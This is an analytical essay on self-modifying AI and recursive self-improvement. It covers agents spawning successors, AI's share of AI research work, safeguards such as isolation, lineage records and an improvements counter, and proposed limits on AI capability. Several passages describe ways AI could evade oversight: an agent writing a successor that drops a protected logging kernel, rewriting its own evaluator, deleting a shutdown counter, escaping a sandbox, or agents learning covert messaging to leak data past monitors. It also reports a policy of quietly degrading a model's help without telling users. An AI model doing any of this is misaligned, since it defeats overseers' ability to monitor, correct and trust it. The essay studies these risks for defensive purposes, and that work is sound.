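The pair is almost certainly self-modifying, because it meets the definition if we treat the two programs as one system. Whether the loop is closed depends on what the edits do. If the agent only corrects spelling mistakes in the deployment program's messages, its edits won't affect what the deployment program later does to the agent. The pair's class depends on which two programs it contains. A pair containing a coding agent and a program that only rearranges code for speed can do anything the coding agent can, so it belongs with the expert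 systems.

### A program that can only start a successor

An operator might stop an agent from changing its own files but let it create new ones and start programs. The agent could then write a different version of itself in a new folder, start it, pass on its tasks, and shut down. The result is much the same as if the agent had edited itself and restarted.

A new program replaces the old one only if it takes over the old one's job, along with the files and permissions the job needs. A compiler isn't replaced by the programs it produces, and an agent that opens a calculator is using a tool. A partial handover is a borderline case. If an agent hands its email to a new program but keeps its calendar, we could call the new program a replacement or an assistant.

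Successors are also central to how people in the field now use the term "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. This definition does not require the system to edit itself.

A rule against self-editing does not stop an agent from writing a successor that lacks the parts the rule protects. For example, an agent may be unable to remove a protected kernel that records everything it does, but still able to write a successor without one. The kernel is therefore fixed within the agent but changeable across its successors. The same applies to the agent's evaluator and to any goals written into its code.

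Successors also differ from self-edits because the original can remain, which lets an operator compare the two versions and go back to the old one. But if every copy starts one new copy a day and none shuts down, there will be 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 copies after ten days.

Taking away permission to start programs mostly solves the problem, but there are ways around it. A script on a web page can't replace the browser. It could draw an imitation browser inside the page, but this would be slower and control only that page. It would be more effective to get the user to download and run a file. An agent with internet access and a way to pay might rent a computer elsewhere and start its successor there. The list of what a program can write to therefore has to include the computers it can reach and the people who might act for it.

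An agent that hands its whole job to a successor is self-modifying for nearly every practical purpose. It belongs with the expert systems if it uses knowledge to design the successor, and the loop is closed if the successor can start another.

### A company whose models help build the next model

Anthropic has published more figures on this than most companies. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from the company's securities filing, as reported in a Chinese news item, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

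These numbers overstate Claude's share of the work, because writing code is only one part of building a model and more code isn't always better. When the increase per engineer was only eightfold, Anthropic wrote that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

A broader measure, covering research as well as programming, is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1 per cent in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work, which means it did large parts under close human direction. It did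 not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

People still choose the goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a study in which AI agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. According to the essay, people were also better at judging which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

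Some of that advantage has since shrunk. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments once given a problem. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model described experiments, a separate coding agent ran them on one chip, and the model used the results to choose the next experiment. Every model had the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

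The score is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the time the model needs to reach the same level. If the expert needs 20 hours on the chip and the model needs ten, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. With only eight tasks, the uncertainty is large (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

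TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, and it normally supplies a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be chance, and no experts attempted the harder version. The strongest experts also measured random variation in their first experiment and were better than the models at telling it from a real improvement. None of the experts' submissions or the 540 labelled model submissions contained a component that was new to the published literature.

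This help appears to have made Anthropic faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

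A 45-fold increase in code can be consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a rough model in which finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, progress grows with the square root of the work, so researchers have to get four times as much done to double progress and nine times as much to triple it.

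If we count each year as a round, twice the pace means a gain of about two, which is higher than in any published run of self-editing agents. But this is a single ratio with a wide range, and it includes some growth that AI did not cause. We can't tell from it whether the next year's gain will also be above one.

Whether the loop is closed depends partly on what "closed" means. Each new Claude does much of the work on the next one, so the changes Anthropic keeps alter the improver. In that sense, Anthropic as a whole is a closed loop. Chen and colleagues reserve the term for systems that generate, check and apply their own improvements without human review, and by that standard the loop is still open. Both descriptions are accurate, but human review still limits the loop's speed.

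The company fits best among the expert systems that design code, because both its staff and its models work mainly from knowledge and use experiments to check their ideas. This is the least certain of the five verdicts, because nobody designed the classes for organisations and the division of work between people and AI changed a great deal during 2026.

### Where the system ends

An engineer who checked only the network's program files, or only one program of the pair, would have missed the self-modification. The classification should cover the whole system that produces the next version, including any other programs and people involved.

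One way to find the system's boundary is to work backwards from the next version. A part belongs in the system if it helps determine the next version and earlier versions can influence it. An Anthropic engineer who uses Claude to choose between two training methods meets both conditions. The power station that supplies the electricity does not, because Claude doesn't influence how it runs, even though training would stop without it.

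Human reviewers are hard to classify as belonging to either the writable part or the fixed part, because a program can influence them. If a reviewer approves nearly everything without looking, the system behaves almost as it would without one.

One objection is that this makes every engineering firm self-modifying, so the term hardly distinguishes anything. A toolmaker uses its lathes to make parts for better lathes, and a software company writes its next text editor in the current one.

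The objection is right about the label. Self-modifying code is a kind of program, and a toolmaker isn't a program, so it would be reasonable to call a firm self-modifying only when software proposes a large share of the changes to that software. Any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but the share itself makes a real difference. If a product does a share *s* of the work of making its next version, the rest is a bottleneck that limits any speed-up to a factor of

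1/(1 − *s*).

The limit is 1.05 for a text editor that does 5 per cent of the work, and ten for an AI that does 90 per cent. Anthropic's figure can't simply go into this formula, because it measures the share of code written rather than the share of work done. We can also ask what would happen if the firm had to stop using its own product. The software company could switch to a rival's text editor within a day. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic would lose most of its recent speed-up.

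A wider system boundary also makes classification harder in practice, because an engineer can list every file an agent has permission to change, but nobody can list everything a company can change. It therefore helps to classify such a system twice, once for the program alone and once for everything that produces the next version. A Claude agent that can edit its notes but not its weights is an expert system with a fixed model. Anthropic and Claude together can also change the model, though people still decide when that happens.

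## Safeguards for each class

After listing everything that helps produce a system's next version, an engineer can decide how to check it. The check has to suit the system's class. Proving that new code gives the same outputs as the old is the best safeguard for a compiler, but useless for an agent that is supposed to learn something new.

| Class | Main check | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
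| Runtime compilers | Equivalence checking, by proof or by comparing outputs | Work on proofs, or delay while the program waits | Harm in the original program, and errors in the description of the language or processor |
| Performance-driven restructuring | Staged release and rollback | A slower rollout, with two versions to maintain | Faults that appear only under full load, and damage that outlasts the bad version |
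| Narrow code search | Held-out tests | Writing tests that the search can't use | Inputs that neither set of tests covers |
| General evolutionary learning | Isolation, lineage records and an evaluator out of the system's reach | Less realistic tests and less feedback | Behaviour that appears only outside isolation, and flaws in the evaluator |
| Expert systems that design code | The same three, plus review of the design | The same, plus reviewers' time | The same, plus mistakes that the code shares with its explanation |

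These are the most important checks for each class, but most systems need others too. For example, developers should test an evolved agent on held-out tests, and a browser maker can release a new compiler in stages.

In a staged release, the operator gives a small share of the work to the new version and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a web server handles a million requests a day and its new design fails on one request in 10,000. If the operator tries the design on 1 per cent of requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63 per cent on the first day and 95 per cent within three days. About three requests will have failed by then, compared with 300 if the operator had switched all requests at once.

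A small trial can hide a fault that depends on load. Clerk's bad query plan did serious damage because the query ran so often, and it might have looked merely slow in a trial on 1 per cent of requests. Rollback restores the program but not the data, so it won't recover any customer records the new version deleted.

Held-out tests work best when the search can't use them to choose between candidates. A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests. That may be acceptable for one program, but a search that submits 1,000 such programs and keeps every one that passes will keep about 49 of them.

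General learners and code designers can change so much that nobody can list their possible faults in advance. Isolation limits the damage by keeping the system away from other computers and from the public. But it makes tests less realistic, since an agent that books train tickets can't practise on a real booking site. Isolation can also fail. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its sandbox, or isolated environment.

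The safest place for an evaluator is a separate computer that receives a program and returns only a score. Eurisko's protected kernel served a similar purpose on a single machine. But reading error messages is one of the main ways a coding agent finds faults, and a score alone leaves them out. One compromise is to return full messages for practice tests and only a score for the tests that determine which version survives. Even an isolated evaluator can do harm. Gong and colleagues point out that an evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations may keep favouring agents that break the rules.

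### Harm that builds up across versions

Gong and colleagues call the study of how safety changes over repeated self-improvement "evolutionary safety". They imagine two coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well, and uses it again in later tasks. If a company then trains a model on records of those tasks, the model may learn the workaround too, and deleting the saved skill will then not remove the workaround from the model.

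They describe six ways harm can develop. An agent's priorities can drift towards scores, later changes can build on earlier errors, and false information can enter memory. Updates can also weaken a safeguard while improving performance, the evaluator can change or keep favouring the same flaw, and unsafe behaviour can pass to successors.

Researchers have observed parts of this process separately. They have planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input, and some survived later safety training. In other experiments, one model passed traits to another through training data that did not visibly mention them. The most relevant study may be one of agents whose models stayed fixed. Through repeated feedback on their tasks, the agents developed covert ways to communicate and could leak confidential information despite a ban and monitoring of their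 messages.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that these studies do not necessarily show harm accumulating under recursive self-improvement. Their own work is a survey and a testing framework, not an experiment. It gives good reason to look for accumulated harm but does not support any particular estimate of how fast harm accumulates.

To measure it, they compare successive versions with the same evaluator and in the same environment:

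change in risk = *r*(new version) − *r*(old version),

where *r* is the measured rate of one kind of harm. Suppose an agent breaks a permission rule in 3 per cent of test tasks. The next version has rewritten its own evaluator, which reports violations in only 2 per cent of tasks. The original evaluator finds them in 6 per cent. The risk has risen by three percentage points, although the agent's own figures show an improvement.

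An agent's incident rate matters more than its total number of incidents. If an agent causes five incidents in 1,000 tasks and then ten in 4,000, it has become safer per task, with its rate falling from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent. But the people affected still have twice as many incidents to deal with overall, so engineers should report both figures.

A newly discovered fault may also have existed for many versions before anyone tested for it. Lineage records help engineers trace where it began, because they list each version's parent, the changes made and the evaluator that accepted them. With 80 saved versions in a single line and 200 tests for each, testing every version takes 16,000 runs. If the fault stayed once it appeared, an engineer can test the middle version, discard half the line and repeat, which takes at most seven versions, or 1,400 runs. This method can identify the wrong starting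 version if the fault disappeared and then returned.

When agents share skills or learn from one another's outputs, the records should include those links as well as parentage. A link shows only that a fault could have spread, so Gong and colleagues recommend testing the descendants to find out whether they actually inherited it.

### The improvements counter

In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a much simpler safeguard for a primitive system like Eurisko. A counter goes up by one with every self-improvement, such as a new or better heuristic. The system makes about 1,000 such improvements on an ordinary day, and it responds when too many accumulate without review.

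| Unreviewed improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Alert the programmers |
| 50,000 | Keep running, but stop pursuing self-improvement |
| 51,000 | Save everything and shut down |

The last two steps are separate because some learning may happen automatically, so the count can rise a little after the system stops trying to improve.

Programmers clear the count by confirming that they have been watching and that the system still looked all right half an hour ago. This is a much weaker check than reading every improvement. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would leave 29 seconds for each. If the programmers clear the count every evening, it never gets far above 1,000. If they all take two weeks off, it reaches 14,000, which triggers an alert but doesn't interrupt the work.

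Suppose the system speeds up to 10,000 improvements an hour while nobody is watching. The programmers get an alert after one hour, and self-improvement stops after five. If the count keeps rising at the same rate anyway, the system shuts down six minutes later. The system checks the counter after every improvement because a fast enough system could change a great deal between hourly checks. Each check takes almost no computing time.

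The counter's main weakness, which Yudkowsky acknowledges, is that it counts improvements without measuring their size. After 49,999 improvements, the system performs about 5 per cent better if each was a 0.0001 per cent gain, but is about 148 times as capable if each was a 0.01 per cent gain. The count is the same in both cases, so the counter doesn't stop the system in either.

This matters more for today's self-editing agents than it did for Eurisko, because they make fewer and larger changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score in only 80 rounds. If the counter had recorded one improvement per round, it would still have been far from its first alert. An engineer could set a lower threshold, or weight each change by how much it raises the score on held-out tests. But weighting requires a good evaluator, and the counter is useful largely because it works without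 one.

The system might also delete the counter. A program that tidies its own code could treat an unexplained routine that blocks improvement as a bug. Yudkowsky hoped the alarm would go off before a primitive system could do this. For a more advanced AI, he wanted pausing to be one of its goals, so that further unsupervised growth became slightly undesirable when the counter reached 50,000 and highly undesirable at 51,000. If the goal failed, ordinary code would still force a shutdown at 51,050.

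Nobody can reliably write such a goal into a language model, so the counter should run on a computer that the agent can't change. A counter would be pointless for a browser's compiler, which could produce thousands of harmless translations a day. For agents that edit themselves, it takes so few resources that there is little reason to leave it out, even though it will miss some cases it is meant to catch.

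### Limits on capability

A measure of capability would avoid the counter's main weakness. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The companies would not cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

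loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*, and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

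On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed perplexity as the measure for a broader proposal to set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

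Any limit would need frequent review. OpenAI has published losses for 13 models, which it tested on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.02 below the latest model's loss would have allowed almost 11 months of progress at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one.

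Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures and agrees on the need to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thinks using loss as a limit has three drawbacks.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

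Kaplan's second objection is that a company could, with almost no effort, make its model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately crude example of a model that never produces the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z.

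A developer can double a model's perplexity by making it give one rare character a tiny probability. Suppose a model predicts one character at a time and always gives the correct one a probability of one half. If its developer retrains it to give Z a probability of 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>, and one character in 1,000 is a Z, its perplexity rises from 2 to about 4. The model can still do almost everything it did before. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might find it hard to decide whether a company had changed its tokens or its training objective for a legitimate reason.

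The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit then loosened, or somebody stole the methods, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a delay gives people more time and companies could correct the standard as its faults appeared. Their support seems right if the limit is one measure among several, but Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against relying on it alone.

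Kaplan would also track capability after all training is complete, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica plans to track AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Of these measures, the research speed-up is the closest to the loop's gain, so it is the most useful for detecting a runaway loop.

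A limit on loss would catch a company that trains its next model with help from the current one, but not the Darwin Gödel Machine or SICA, which change the code around a fixed model and so can't change its loss. A capability test would detect their improvement only if the testers ran the model with the evolved tools.

### Forgoing self-improvement

A developer could instead rule out self-improvement. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes a powerful AI that people build from algorithms they understand. It does not modify itself extensively, and people monitor it continuously. Its advantage might come from running on very many computers. Keeping its goals stable and limiting its dangerous abilities would be much simpler than in a system that kept redesigning itself.

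A commenter in the page's discussion accepts that we could describe a neural network in training as improving itself, but argues that current training doesn't change the algorithm beyond what people understand. A retrained network could therefore count as self-modifying code and still meet Arbital's definition.

Forgoing self-improvement means losing whatever capability it would have added, which nobody knows in advance. METR's rough estimate for Anthropic gives some idea of the loss. If a company works at twice its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, giving up that help would leave it working at 1.2 times its earlier pace. It would then need 20 months to do what a rival with AI help does in 12.

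A developer would give up much less by adopting this safeguard if every rival adopted it too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind China.

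An AI that can't edit its own code might still modify itself in effect by writing a separate program to do some of its thinking. Arbital compares this to people, who can't rewrite their own brains but built calculators to do arithmetic differently. Preventing an AI from doing this could require constant supervision, and some cases might still go unnoticed.

One commenter on the page objects that self-modification is no different in kind from AI systems helping to design other AI systems. The commenter argues that if developers can control their current AI, its help in designing the next one shouldn't make control much harder, and if they can't, they have already lost. On this view, the real danger is an AI that is much better at designing AI than at helping people control it.

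The person replying in the discussion expects that imbalance and cites Eurisko, which made some improvements to itself but left every problem of control to Lenat. The commenter answers that this doesn't show AI will be no help at all. Anthropic's agents later did very well on a problem about supervising stronger models, which partly supports the commenter. But people had chosen that problem and given it a clear score, and many questions about control have no such score. So it makes sense to restrict self-improvement according to how well people can check the results, which may not require banning it entirely.

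### Where companies and lawmakers draw the line

Companies have mostly set thresholds by the pace of AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set one "critical" threshold at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI planned to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a lower threshold, two years of average progress in one year.

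METR's estimate of about twice the earlier pace would be close to Anthropic's old threshold and far below OpenAI's, though all three use different baselines. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cite that decision in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). According to Faisal, Anthropic did delay pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about self-improvement.

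A company whose models do much of its research could cross these thresholds. A search for one faster kernel would cross them only if it greatly accelerated the whole company. A self-editing agent at a university would not cross them, because the thresholds apply to the companies' own work.

Anthropic has also tried restricting what other people do with its models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, including pretraining, large-scale training infrastructure and specialised chips. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The model would still help, but less effectively and without telling the user, for example because Anthropic's software had altered the prompt. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic walked the policy back after an outcry from researchers.

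While it was in force, the policy applied to requests based on their subject, not on what the resulting system could change. It might have hindered a rival building its next model, but it would probably have treated an agent rewriting its own file editor as ordinary coding. It also did not stop Anthropic from using its own best model for AI research. Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, opposes slowing recursive self-improvement, but he argued that a company that wants to slow it should instead withhold its top model from its own frontier research and give everyone else access.

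Amodei has since proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. This would set a minimum length for part of each round, though older models could keep working in the meantime. His principles for legislation also include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

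The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. By Jaffe and Sherburn's metric, the leading models' efficiency at AI experiments has recently doubled about every three months. If that continued, efficiency would double six more times before the measures took effect.

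The growth limits apply to companies that build frontier models, so they would probably miss a small group that evolves an agent around a model it rents. The liability rule could reach further because it depends on what a model does to other people, not on how anyone improved it. If an evolved agent damaged a stranger's website, a court might still have to decide whether the model's developer or the group that evolved the agent's tools was at fault.
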